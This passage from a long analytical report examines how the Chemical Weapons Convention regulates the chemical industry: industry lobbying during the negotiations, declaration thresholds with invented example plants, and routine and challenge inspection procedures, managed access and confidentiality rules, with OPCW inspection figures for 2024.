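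Britain's best-known trials were at military sites and dealt with challenge inspections. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), by a technical adviser to the British delegation, explained that negotiators had first imagined these inspections as rare and dramatic measures of last resort, and that their scope was particularly hard to settle. The rule under discussion would let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and no defence ministry wanted foreigners walking freely around a nuclear weapons store.

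If the host closes its most secret rooms, inspectors will suspect those rooms. Britain's solution was random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a limited number of buildings or rooms to enter. The host exposes only part of the site, but it cannot safely hide anything because it does not know in advance which part the inspectors will choose. Britain tested the method in four trials at military facilities and concluded that, even where nuclear weapons were stored, inspectors could do their job without learning secrets unrelated to the treaty.

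The British trials influenced the treaty, which names random selective access as one of the methods a host may use under managed access. The trials were a better test of whether a base could protect its secrets than of whether inspectors would detect a violation, since a government inspecting its own bases has no violation to hide. A random sample can also miss a small store of weapons on a large site.

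The United States used two trials to test a different method, which East Germany had proposed. The inspectors began with the least intrusive checks and took each further step only if the earlier results made it necessary. A site cleared early would therefore reveal very little. But someone had to decide after each step whether doubts remained, and the inspectors needed a mandate that let them stop or go on. Greco thought this method could be combined with the British one.

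In August 1991 Australia held a trial at a chemical manufacturing plant in Melbourne, this time to demonstrate a routine inspection to chemists attending a workshop for countries in South-East Asia and the South Pacific. Apart from Australia, only Indonesia and Myanmar from that region belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, so most of the governments represented, if they signed, would have to apply rules they had not helped to write.

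According to several trial reports, inspectors and their hosts could settle disputes over secrets quickly only if they cooperated. This bore on who would choose the plants to be inspected, which mattered a great deal to companies. If a foreign government could nominate a plant, the plant's managers would feel accused and be less willing to help. Greco argued that a random draw, which West Germany had proposed, suited the industry better than a British plan based on quotas.

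### The proposal to inspect more plants

In 1991 the draft treaty provided for costly and intrusive routine inspections of a small fraction of the world's chemical plants, chosen because they handled listed chemicals. A government that wanted to cheat could use one of the many plants inspectors would never visit. By 1988 West Germany had already suggested "ad hoc" inspections of other plants, and Britain later proposed its own version.

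CEFIC wanted inspectors on these extra visits to check only that a plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that includes the nerve agents and has little or no commercial use. Inspectors would then have less reason to study a company's ordinary products. Most Western governments thought such a narrow check would be less effective, and wanted the visits to cover Schedules 2 and 3, which include chemicals that industry uses in large quantities.

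The industry associations met the Geneva delegations from 24 to 27 June 1991 and submitted a joint paper. They proposed that every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients be open to random inspection, whether or not it handled a listed chemical. In return, they wanted procedures that protected their legitimate business interests.

Companies asked for more inspections because of how the existing draft would have distributed them. The plants that handled listed dual-use chemicals were mainly in Western countries, so Western firms would have received most of the inspections, while many of their competitors elsewhere would have received none.

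A larger pool also makes a visit to any one plant less likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that inspectors can make 250 random visits a year to a list of 1,000 plants. Each plant then has a one in four chance of a visit. If the list instead has 25,000 plants, roughly the number that the Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty to cover, the chance is one in a hundred. This assumes that the inspection budget stays much the same. If governments hired more inspectors as they added plants, the chance of a visit would not fall, although a company's competitors would still be subject to inspection too.

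The proposal also strengthened the treaty, because a government could no longer count on an unlisted plant being safe from inspection. A stronger ban did not conflict with the companies' own interests, which helps explain why they could make the offer in public.

Sweden proposed its own broad system, which would select plants by their production processes. The proposal listed nine processes, which together covered a very large part of the industry, and treated a whole plant site as a single facility. Sweden also wanted to move away from facility agreements, which set the terms of inspection for each plant in advance. The industry strongly supported these agreements because they could take account of each plant's particular secrets, although negotiating so many of them would be costly.

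The US government at first favoured the industry's plan. Then officials realised that some highly sensitive military sites also made or stored chemicals that the treaty would control. A rule covering every capable plant would open those sites to routine international visits, so American negotiators narrowed the definition. This left more of the burden on the commercial firms that the plan was meant to relieve.

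Some developing countries wanted a narrower definition because they feared that wider inspections would harm their young chemical industries. The list-based system had mostly left their plants alone. Many of these countries already regarded Western controls on chemical exports as discriminatory and as a barrier to acquiring technology. American companies saw a more equal distribution of inspections as fair, but a country with a few new plants could see it as another burden imposed by richer competitors.

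The negotiators eventually extended routine inspections well beyond the listed chemicals, to larger producers of many ordinary organic chemicals, but not as far as the industry had asked. West Germany, Britain and Sweden had all put forward wider schemes, so the Office of Technology Assessment gives the companies too much credit for the idea when it describes the extension as a response to the June proposal. The industry's contribution was that governments wanting more inspections no longer had to worry that their own chemical companies would fight them.

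Even so, the change took time, and Greco found in November 1991 that no wider scheme had yet entered the rolling text. Walker (2024), who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office from 1985, recalls in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* that the industrial checks came out of heavily contested negotiations. Walker writes that covering every relevant site was neither practical nor politically achievable. Negotiators relied on challenge inspections to reach the sites that routine visits would miss.

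Governments also finished the treaty. In March 1992, when about a fifth of the rolling text was still in dispute, Australia presented a complete draft with a suggested compromise on every open issue. The committee's chairman drew heavily on this draft. By June, the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) listed industrial verification among the major issues, alongside challenge inspections and the destruction of old weapons.

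McCormack believes that the talks would not have ended in 1992 without the Australian draft, though he wrote his article to describe Australia's achievements. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, considers political change in the Soviet Union the critical influence. The two explanations are compatible, since the Australian compromise would have been of little use if Moscow had still rejected inspections. Companies are not the main cause of the treaty in either explanation, but they did influence the rules for inspecting their own plants.

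### Trade secrets and military secrets

American negotiators often cited companies' worries about trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment considered military and intelligence secrets a much greater problem in the talks. These secrets caused the most difficulty in negotiating challenge inspections, because a state could request one at a base or intelligence facility with no connection to the chemical industry.

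Greco writes that business information dominated the discussion of confidentiality at first, and that national security became prominent only as the talks advanced. By late 1991, US administration officials were questioning the principle that states could not refuse inspections, which their own government had proposed in 1984, and some wanted a limited right of refusal. Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States jointly proposed requiring inspectors to agree on a site's boundary with the inspected state. Critics objected that the inspected state would ultimately decide the boundary. Several non-aligned countries also resisted mandatory inspections because they feared losing confidential information.

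The two accounts are compatible. Trade secrets were an early reason for caution, and one that diplomats could discuss openly. Protecting military secrets became more pressing once the Soviet Union accepted inspections and Western governments had to think about inspections of their own bases. Some of the caution that negotiators expressed on behalf of industry may therefore also have served defence ministries.

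Companies gained from this overlap, because the methods that protect a weapons store also protect a chemical process. But governments kept control of the rules. In 1989 France proposed the treaty's separate annex on confidential information. Under the draft, a state or the head of the new organisation would decide what counted as confidential. Greco noticed that the draft did not mention requests from the companies that owned the inspected plants. A firm would have to ask its government to protect its data.

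### What the industry asked for and what it got

| Industry's aim | Result in the treaty | Where governments decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of trade secrets | A confidentiality annex and managed access | States, not companies, designate information as confidential |
| An agreement on inspection terms for each plant | Required for Schedule 1 plants and normally for Schedule 2 plants | Optional for all other plants |
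| Less intrusive inspections | Advance notice and time limits for routine visits | A challenge inspection can still go to any site |
| Extra inspections that look only for Schedule 1 chemicals (CEFIC) | Largely adopted: their particular aim is to confirm that a plant has no Schedule 1 chemicals | Inspectors also check that the plant's activities match its declaration |
| Random inspections of every plant able to make weapons or their ingredients | Routine inspections of many plants that handle no listed chemicals | The United States and some developing countries narrowed the definition |

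## What chemical companies must declare

Most companies covered by the CWC comply with it by filling in forms. Whether a company must file depends on which chemical it handles, what it does with it and how much it handles in a year. The treaty's verification annex sets the threshold quantities. The negotiators left several awkward cases open, and members have been settling them since 1997 in decisions that the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) explains.

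### From the plant to The Hague

A company first works out which of its activities count as production, processing or consumption. Production means forming a chemical through a chemical reaction. Processing means a physical step, such as purification or dilution, that does not convert the chemical into another one. Repackaging does not count as processing. Consumption means converting the chemical into another one.

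The company then works out the weight of the chemical itself. A plant that uses 12 tonnes of a 65 percent solution reports 7.8 tonnes. The company must also include intermediates that never leave the production line, if they are stable enough for someone to draw them off, a rule members agreed on only in 2004. Since plants often don't measure such intermediates, a company may calculate the amount of a Schedule 2 intermediate from theory.

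Next, the company sends its figures to the National Authority. In Britain this is the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), which works under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The authority combines the companies' reports, and the state files them with the OPCW.

The state must report on the past year within 90 days of the year's end, so by the end of March. For Schedules 2 and 3, it must also forecast the coming year's activities by early November and declare any activity it adds later at least five days before that activity begins. For unlisted organic chemicals, it only updates a list of sites once a year. The OPCW tracks which states have filed in documents such as *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

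For years, the list of declared sites contained outdated entries. Some National Authorities thought they could remove a plant by leaving it out of the yearly update, but the OPCW took a missing update to mean that nothing had changed, so inspectors visited plants that no longer had anything to declare. In 2008 the OPCW's staff recommended that states replace the whole list every year, and states now replace about 99 percent of the entries annually.

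### Plant data and national totals

A plant that handles more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical must declare the most. According to the treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the declaration includes the plant's owner, address, building and production capacity, and whether it makes other products. It also includes how much of each chemical the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for what purpose.

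The Schedule 3 rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* require less information. The company gives its output as a range, the lowest being 30 to 200 tonnes, and does not state its capacity. For a site that makes unlisted organic chemicals, the state reports the owner, location, main activities, approximate number of plants and a range for total output, but need not name the chemicals.

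States also file national totals for how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. For each Schedule 3 chemical, the totals cover only production, imports and exports. States break the trade figures down by partner country but do not identify companies or shipments. A trading firm that imports and resells a Schedule 2 chemical therefore adds to the national total even though it has no plant to declare. States do not file national totals for unlisted organic chemicals.

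The OPCW can use the trade totals to compare one country's exports with another's imports, but the figures often disagree, and the OPCW calls the mismatches a long-standing problem. A shipment may leave in one year and arrive in the next, customs officers may not know the rules, or a clerk may confuse units. Because there are so many innocent explanations, a mismatch is weak evidence that someone has diverted a chemical to weapons.

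### The thresholds

The treaty sets one threshold for reporting and often a higher one for routine inspection. The thresholds below are amounts per year, and the duty applies only above them.

| Chemicals | Reporting threshold | Routine inspection threshold | Activities that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | No minimum at a country's main facility or its one extra facility for protective work; 100 g at other research, medical or drug facilities | All declared facilities | Production; states also report every international transfer |
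| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg | Production, processing, consumption |
| Schedule 2, other part A chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Production, processing, consumption |
| Schedule 2, part B (precursors) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Production, processing, consumption |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Production |
| Unlisted discrete organic chemicals | 200 tonnes of all of them together at one site | 200 tonnes | Production by synthesis |
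| Those containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical at a plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at a plant | Production by synthesis |

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site also gives the Schedule 1 rules, which, unlike the others, limit how much a country may have. A member may hold at most 1 tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

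The last row is stricter than the one above it because those three elements occur in the classic chemical weapons. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard gas contains sulfur. Inspectors are more interested in a plant that already handles chemicals containing these elements than in one that makes something like a simple solvent.

### Three invented plants

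Suppose that three companies in the same country each run one plant and make nothing else that counts.

The first plant makes 900 kg of a Schedule 2 precursor. This is below the 1-tonne threshold, so the state does not declare the plant and the OPCW cannot inspect it routinely. The state would have to declare the plant if it had made 1.1 tonnes two years earlier or planned to do so next year, because the Schedule 2 test covers the previous three years and the coming one. The 900 kg may still appear in a national total. If another firm in the country makes 300 kg, national production is 1.2 tonnes, and the state must report that figure without naming either firm. The government may require small producers to report to it so that it can count such amounts, but the treaty's guidelines leave the method to each state.

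The second plant makes 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. The state must declare the plant, its location, the purpose of the production and the output as a range, in this case 30 to 200 tonnes. It must also forecast next year's output, again as a range. The plant makes less than 200 tonnes, so it does not receive routine inspections. The range hides the exact output from competitors, but if this is the country's only producer, anyone who sees the national production total will know the plant's output.

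The third makes 250 tonnes of an unlisted organic chemical that contains no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The state lists the site with a production range of "under 1,000 tonnes". The company does not have to forecast its output or identify the chemical. According to the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW can select the site at random for inspection.

So the only plant that can receive a routine inspection is the one whose product isn't on any of the treaty's lists of chemicals. Besides watching dangerous chemicals, the treaty uses its list of organic chemical sites to find equipment that someone could turn to weapons. The US government stated this purpose when it proposed national rules in 1999, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. All three plants remain open to a challenge inspection.

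The rules for the first plant also depend on which part of Schedule 2 lists its product. If the 900 kg had been an ordinary part A chemical, the state would have had to declare the plant, but inspectors could not have visited it routinely. If the chemical had been marked with an asterisk, the plant would have been subject to both declaration and routine inspection. The UK government (2025) tells companies that every Schedule 2 reporting threshold is one-tenth of the inspection threshold, so the OPCW can learn about a growing plant well before it is large enough to inspect.

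### How commercial use shaped the rules

The schedules rank chemicals by more than toxicity. The American proposal of 1999 also listed whether armies have used a chemical and how useful it is commercially. Phosgene is highly toxic, armies have used it, and it is very useful commercially. It is in Schedule 3, so a company can make up to 30 tonnes of it a year without declaring its plant, whereas the strictest Schedule 2 threshold is 1 kg.

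The inspection threshold is higher still. A country would have to declare a plant that made 160 tonnes of phosgene in a year, the same weight as the chlorine released near Ypres in 1915, but the plant would make too little for a routine inspection. A plant that makes only chlorine doesn't have to be declared, however much it makes, because chlorine is on no schedule and contains no carbon.

Schedule 3 also leaves out the many firms that only use these chemicals. A plastics maker that buys 5,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and converts it all into other products does not have to declare its plant for doing so. If Schedule 3 counted consumption, as Schedule 2 does, the treaty would cover far more of the industry's customers.

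The rules for unlisted chemicals have large exemptions. Companies do not have to declare a site that makes only hydrocarbons (compounds of carbon and hydrogen), however large it is, or a site that makes only explosives. In 1997 members also exempted polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, but not the smaller molecules used to make them. These exemptions exclude much of the petrochemical and plastics business. The explosives exemption may owe more to defence ministries than to commercial interests, since the United States had already tried in 1991 to keep sensitive military sites out of the wider inspections that industry wanted.

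The hydrocarbon exemption applies only to sites that make no other organic chemicals. If a site synthesises 5,000 tonnes of ethylene and 10 tonnes of another organic chemical, the state must declare the site with an output of 5,010 tonnes. According to the OPCW, some plant staff and National Authorities have misunderstood this.

Companies also report when they don't need to. A pesticide or drug maker that buys its active ingredient and only mixes it into a product has not produced a chemical as the treaty defines production. Such mistakes have caused a large share of the unnecessary inspections of organic chemical sites. The treaty's exemptions save a company work only if someone there understands them, and they are harder to understand for small firms that had not followed the negotiations.

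Even Schedule 1 has an exception for medical use. A state must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before sending saxitoxin, a poison on that schedule, to another country, but it may give notice at the time of transfer if the shipment is for medical or diagnostic purposes and contains 5 milligrams or less.

### Mixtures with low concentrations

The treaty generally exempts mixtures that contain a low concentration of a listed chemical, but it does not define "low". Members should require declarations when the chemical is easy enough to recover, and its total weight large enough, to be a risk, but the treaty left the guidelines for later. A low concentration limit would require declarations from many companies that handle diluted products, while a high one would make it easier for a cheat to hide a chemical by diluting it.

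In May 2000 members agreed that mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor need not be declared. They did not agree on a limit for the more dangerous chemicals in part A of Schedule 2 until December 2009, more than twelve years after the treaty entered into force. That limit is 1 percent, but a plant handling a mixture containing between 1 and 10 percent is also exempt if its annual amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold.

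A fixed percentage is easier to apply than a judgement about recovery, but it does not account for the total weight of the chemical. If a company produces 1,000 tonnes of a mixture that is 30 percent a Schedule 3 chemical, it has made 300 tonnes of the chemical, ten times the reporting threshold, and need not declare it. At 31 percent, it would have to declare all 310 tonnes.

Although the percentages are settled, countries still apply different concentration limits, which the OPCW gives as one reason why import and export figures don't match. Two firms with the same product may therefore still face different paperwork, the problem Perry Robinson identified in 1998. Unlisted organic chemicals have no exemption for low concentrations.

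### Fermentation and "synthesis"

The other dispute concerns biological production methods. In December 1997 members decided that producing a scheduled chemical includes making it through a biochemical or biologically mediated reaction, so using microbes to make one did not exempt a company from declaring it.

For unlisted organic chemicals, the treaty counts only production "by synthesis", and the OPCW handbook's section on these chemicals has no matching rule on biological methods. Ethanol is a discrete organic chemical, so a chemical plant that synthesised more than 200 tonnes of it a year (about 250,000 litres) would have to be declared. A distillery can make the same quantity with yeast. If fermentation counts as synthesis, the distillery would have to be declared too, along with fuel-ethanol plants and many biotechnology companies.

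The wide reading fits the treaty's definition of production as formation through a chemical reaction, since the reactions inside a yeast cell are chemical reactions. It would also give two factories that make the same product the same duties. But the list is meant to find plants that someone could use for weapons, and a distillery is poorly suited to making nerve agent. Adding thousands of such sites would draw random inspections away from more relevant ones. Fermenters are a more serious concern for toxins, but toxins can be used as weapons in amounts far below 200 tonnes, so the list would be a crude way to find the plants that matter.

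The OPCW's scientific advisers have discussed biologically mediated synthesis several times. *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (OPCW, 2014) covered it, and the advisory board's 2017 agenda included the results of a survey of such processes. The 2022 handbook, published 25 years after the treaty entered into force, still had no agreed answer on whether companies must generally declare unlisted chemicals made biologically. The delay benefits companies that would otherwise have to file declarations, although nothing in these documents shows that their lobbying caused it.

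### Changes to the schedules

Members did not change the schedules for more than twenty years. In 2018, attackers in England used Novichok, a type of nerve agent the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia objected at first but changed its position after other states accepted its proposal to add further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

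Members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, raising the number of entries in the three schedules from 43 to 47. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) sets out the new list. There is no sign of another change since, and none of the 25 latest OPCW documents in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, dated from mid-September to 2 November 2026, amends the schedules.

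Using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. The amendment added quantity limits and requirements for declaration and inspection. It probably met little commercial resistance because Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses, so hardly any company had sales to lose. Moving a bulk chemical from Schedule 3 to Schedule 2 would be much harder, because every large user would then have to report its consumption.

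### Small, adaptable plants

Output thresholds measure how much a plant makes, which is a poor guide to what it could make. This is clearest for custom manufacturers, which change products often and need flexible equipment. Suppose one of them makes 25 tonnes a year of each of five unlisted chemicals containing phosphorus or fluorine. Each chemical is below the 30-tonne threshold and the total of 125 tonnes is below the 200-tonne threshold, so the plant does not have to be declared. Yet it makes about 2.4 tonnes a week, more than twice the amount of Schedule 1 chemicals that a whole country may hold. The comparison shows only scale, because making nerve agent would require different ingredients and much better protection for workers.

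The way governments count can widen the gap. Under current American rules (eCFR), a company calculates its Schedule 3 production range for a site by adding up the output of only those plants that each made more than 30 tonnes. Two plants on the same site that made 25 tonnes each would add nothing to the total.

The usual reply is that declarations are only one part of the treaty. The general purpose criterion has no minimum quantity, so making a weapon is illegal even in an undeclared plant. Inspectors can also visit a plant of any size during a challenge inspection.

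This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. The criterion makes a secret weapons batch illegal but does not help anyone find it, and a government must already suspect something before it requests a challenge inspection. The Schedule 2 rules help more with detection, because a small plant that used more than a tonne of a listed precursor would have to declare it, even if the final product weighed much less. But a cheat could leave the plant out of its declaration, and the rule would not cover a company that started from unlisted ingredients or Schedule 3 chemicals.

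Lower thresholds would cover more of these plants, but the extra paperwork would fall on the firms with the fewest staff to do it, and the OPCW would have many more harmless sites to sort through. Suppliers can also check small buyers, since they can question an order of any size, including one far too small to appear in a declaration. In December 2026, Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) reported that the OPCW had published guidelines to help chemical companies check their customers and spot suspicious orders.

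## How plants are inspected and trade secrets protected

Most companies that declare a plant get no inspection that year. At the end of 2024, 5,072 industrial sites were open to routine inspection, and inspectors had visited 200 during the year, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). DESNZ tells British companies that a routine visit is largely an audit of the site's declaration.

### One inspection from start to finish

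Suppose the OPCW selects a plant that makes 250 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical, like the one in the earlier example. The company has no say in the selection. The OPCW chooses at random, but weights the draw to spread inspections fairly around the world and to reflect what it knows about each site.

The OPCW notifies the National Authority at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach the plant. India's CWC National Authority acknowledges the notice within an hour, then tells the company when the team will arrive and who is on it. By then it is too late to reject an inspector, because governments receive the OPCW's list of inspectors in advance and have 30 days to object to a name. A company that distrusts an inspector's nationality or former employer therefore has to persuade its government to object within that period.

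The company has five days to clear desks, brief staff and decide what to cover. Government escorts accompany the inspectors. India's CWC National Authority instructs its escorts both to protect the plant's confidential information and to clear up any doubts. These duties can conflict when the quickest way to settle a doubt is to let inspectors into an area the company wants closed to them.

The visit begins with a briefing by plant staff, which can last up to three hours. The inspectors then have 24 hours, unless the host government agrees to more time. They concentrate on the plant that makes the declared chemicals. The site around it can also include offices, repair shops, warehouses and research laboratories, according to the treaty text published by FAS. Inspectors may ask to enter those areas if they see something they cannot explain, but they have to agree with the government's representatives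 on how much access they get.

Inspectors may interview staff in front of the government's representatives, who can object to irrelevant questions. Inspectors must ask the host to take any photographs. At this type of plant, they see records only if both sides agree that the records would help.

Inspectors may also ask for a sample. Plant staff normally take it while the inspectors watch, and the host can keep a duplicate. The inspectors analyse the sample on site if possible. At this type of plant, they need the government's consent to send it to an outside laboratory.

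Within 24 hours of finishing, the team gives the host its preliminary findings in writing, with a list of every sample and document it wants to take, so the company knows what is leaving the site. The inspectors write a factual report within ten days, the government may add comments, and the report reaches the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If the report contains "uncertainties", the Director-General must ask the government to explain them. If the explanation does not resolve them, the matter goes to the Executive Council, the 41 member states that supervise the OPCW's work.

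Nearly all these rights belong to the government, so a firm whose National Authority is weak or careless has little protection of its own.

### How the rules differ by type of plant

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections* (2015) sets out the treaty's time limits for American companies. The table combines these limits with the treaty's rules on selection and access.

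| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 24 hours before the team enters the country (72 for a first visit) | 48 hours before it reaches the site | 120 hours before it reaches the site | 120 hours before it reaches the site |
| Longest visit | Set by the facility agreement | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Choice of site | By risk | By risk | Weighted random draw | Weighted random draw |
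| Records | Set by the facility agreement | Inspectors may see those that help show nobody has diverted the chemical | Only if both sides agree | Only if both sides agree |
| Rest of the site | Set by the facility agreement | The host must give access to clear up an ambiguity, but may manage it | Both sides agree the extent | Both sides agree the extent |
| Routine visits a year | The OPCW decides | At most two per site | At most two per site, within a national limit | At most two per site, within a national limit |

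Inspection rules are less strict for chemicals with more commercial use. A Schedule 2 plant gets less than half the notice of a Schedule 3 plant, and its inspection can last four times as long. The difference follows the treaty's ranking of chemicals by risk, but it also gives inspectors the weakest powers at the largest group of sites.

### Facility agreements

A facility agreement can settle in advance which areas of a plant inspectors enter, what equipment they bring and how they handle samples. The OPCW and the government normally conclude one within 90 days of the first inspection of a Schedule 2 plant, unless both consider it unnecessary. Under the treaty text in Acts Online's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, plants that make unlisted chemicals have no such agreement unless the inspected state asks for one.

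These agreements protect secrets such as an unusual arrangement of equipment that would show a competitor how a process works. The company can explain the problem beforehand instead of arguing with inspectors during the visit. This can help inspectors too, because a team with only 96 hours loses less time to disputes. But the agreements also make inspections more predictable, since a manager who knows the usual route also knows which rooms are not on it.

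### Limits on the number of visits

The two-visit limit protects staff time and stops inspectors from learning a process gradually over many visits. At present it barely reduces the chance of detecting violations. The OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024 took place at 200 different sites, so no site reached the limit.

The national limit matters more. The most inspections of Schedule 3 and other chemical plants that a country can receive each year is three plus 5 percent of the number of such sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 20 sites can receive four inspections, enough for a fifth of its plants, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive 20, enough for 2 percent. The limit therefore favours companies in countries with large chemical industries, where a cheat would also have the most places to hide. Western companies had asked in 1991 for inspections to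 cover more of their competitors, and the maximum also spares Western companies in the biggest producing countries some inspections.

### Managed access

Under managed access, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms to inspect, a method that Britain tested before 1993. In exceptional cases, it can admit only selected inspectors to an area. The treaty sets out these methods for challenge inspections, but a government may also use them at plants that make unlisted chemicals and at Schedule 2 plants without a facility agreement.

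The method works best when the company's secret differs from what inspectors need to know. A company may want to hide its catalyst, the substance that speeds up a reaction, and the temperature of its process. Inspectors are more interested in whether the equipment resists corrosion, whether the ventilation could protect workers from a very toxic product, and what leaves through the waste pipes. The company can cover the temperature display without hiding what the inspectors need to see.

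The host may limit a sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals and the substances they break down into, which keeps the recipe of an unlisted commercial product secret. But the general purpose criterion also bans unlisted poisons made for weapons, and an analysis limited in this way would not identify one. It could have missed Novichok agents until members added them to Schedule 1. In such cases, the schedules that were meant to guide inspectors also restrict what they can find.

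A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way. Inspectors cannot remove a cover from a machine themselves, but they can record that they were not satisfied.

### The Confidentiality Annex

Managed access protects sensitive information during an inspection, and the Confidentiality Annex covers the information inspectors take back to The Hague. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it classifies what it receives by sensitivity. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. A commission of member states handles some disputes over breaches.

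The protection has gaps. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable if its staff break confidentiality, so a company that loses a valuable process cannot recover the loss from the organisation. Inspectors also normally serve for at most seven years, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), although members now allow the OPCW to rehire some of them. A chemist who leaves for private industry is free of the secrecy agreement after five years, when a manufacturing process may still be very valuable.

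Keeping inspection reports confidential makes violations harder to detect, because few people can check the inspectors' work. An outside chemist, for example, cannot read a report and notice that the team overlooked an odd piece of equipment. Governments receive one another's declarations, and some publish summaries. In Britain, ministers must report to Parliament each year on declarations, inspections and licensing, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains. But readers cannot judge from totals whether a particular inspection was thorough.

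Governments use the same rules for their own secrets. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons has asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected, and it still appears in the annual report as "a State Party".

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections reach only declared plants. For everything else, the treaty relies on one state asking for a challenge inspection of another.

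The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a request for an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If 11 members decline to vote against the inspection, it goes ahead. To block it, the accused state would need support from nearly every region of the world. Negotiators later argued over whether biological investigations should go ahead unless a vote stopped them, or only if a vote approved them.

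The inspected state has other ways to gain time. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country. If it objects to the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site, it can propose another. The new boundary must contain the whole original area, so the state cannot leave out the suspicious building. But negotiations can continue for 72 hours after the team reaches the site, and the state may take up to 108 hours from the team's arrival in the country to let inspectors inside the original boundary. They then have 84 hours to inspect. The team can watch vehicles leaving the site during the wait, which makes it harder to remove a large stock of weapons, but the state can still destroy documents or clean a reactor.

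No challenge inspection had taken place by October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). No state requested one in the treaty's first 28 years, although the OPCW regularly trains for them.

Governments have had reason to suspect violations, as in Syria. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, but the OPCW was never able to confirm that its declaration was complete. The OPCW documented many chemical attacks there after that and identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible for some of them. In one of the best-known attacks, in April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500 (Greengarden 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). No government requested a challenge inspection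 even after this attack.

One reason is that governments had other options. The OPCW notes that members have instead requested other kinds of mission, in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. A country that believes it has been attacked can invite experts to collect samples on its own territory, without negotiating access to a hostile state's buildings.

The procedure also gives an accuser reasons to hesitate. The accuser has to name a site, which may reveal what its spies know. If the accused government has had time to clean up, inspectors may find nothing, and it can present the result as proof of innocence. It could also respond by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military bases. If the Council decides that a request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay. Because nobody has ever used the procedure, the first request would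 be a major diplomatic event, whatever the evidence.

Many countries are not ready to receive an inspection team quickly. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW which airports or border crossings inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. A quarter had not arranged the two-year visas that the treaty requires. Any of these ordinary administrative failures could delay a mission that depends on speed.

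Governments do use the milder steps in the same part of the treaty, such as requests for clarification, which let a government put an accusation on record without an inspection. On 5 March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain formally asked Russia for clarification through the Executive Council. Russia's response was dated 13 March. France sent another letter in May, which the Council's chairperson sent to members in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

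No company has yet suffered the damage to its reputation that managers feared from a challenge inspection.

### Routine inspections today

The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025. The most recent full breakdown by type of plant is for 2024.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Average inspector-days per visit |
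|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 11 |

At the 2024 rate, a plant making unlisted chemicals would be inspected about once in 32 years if every such plant had the same chance of selection. A plant that was cheating would have roughly a 27 percent chance of being inspected at least once in ten years. Sites already inspected under the rules for either Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals are less likely to be selected again, which spreads the burden among companies but makes the risk of a second visit even lower.

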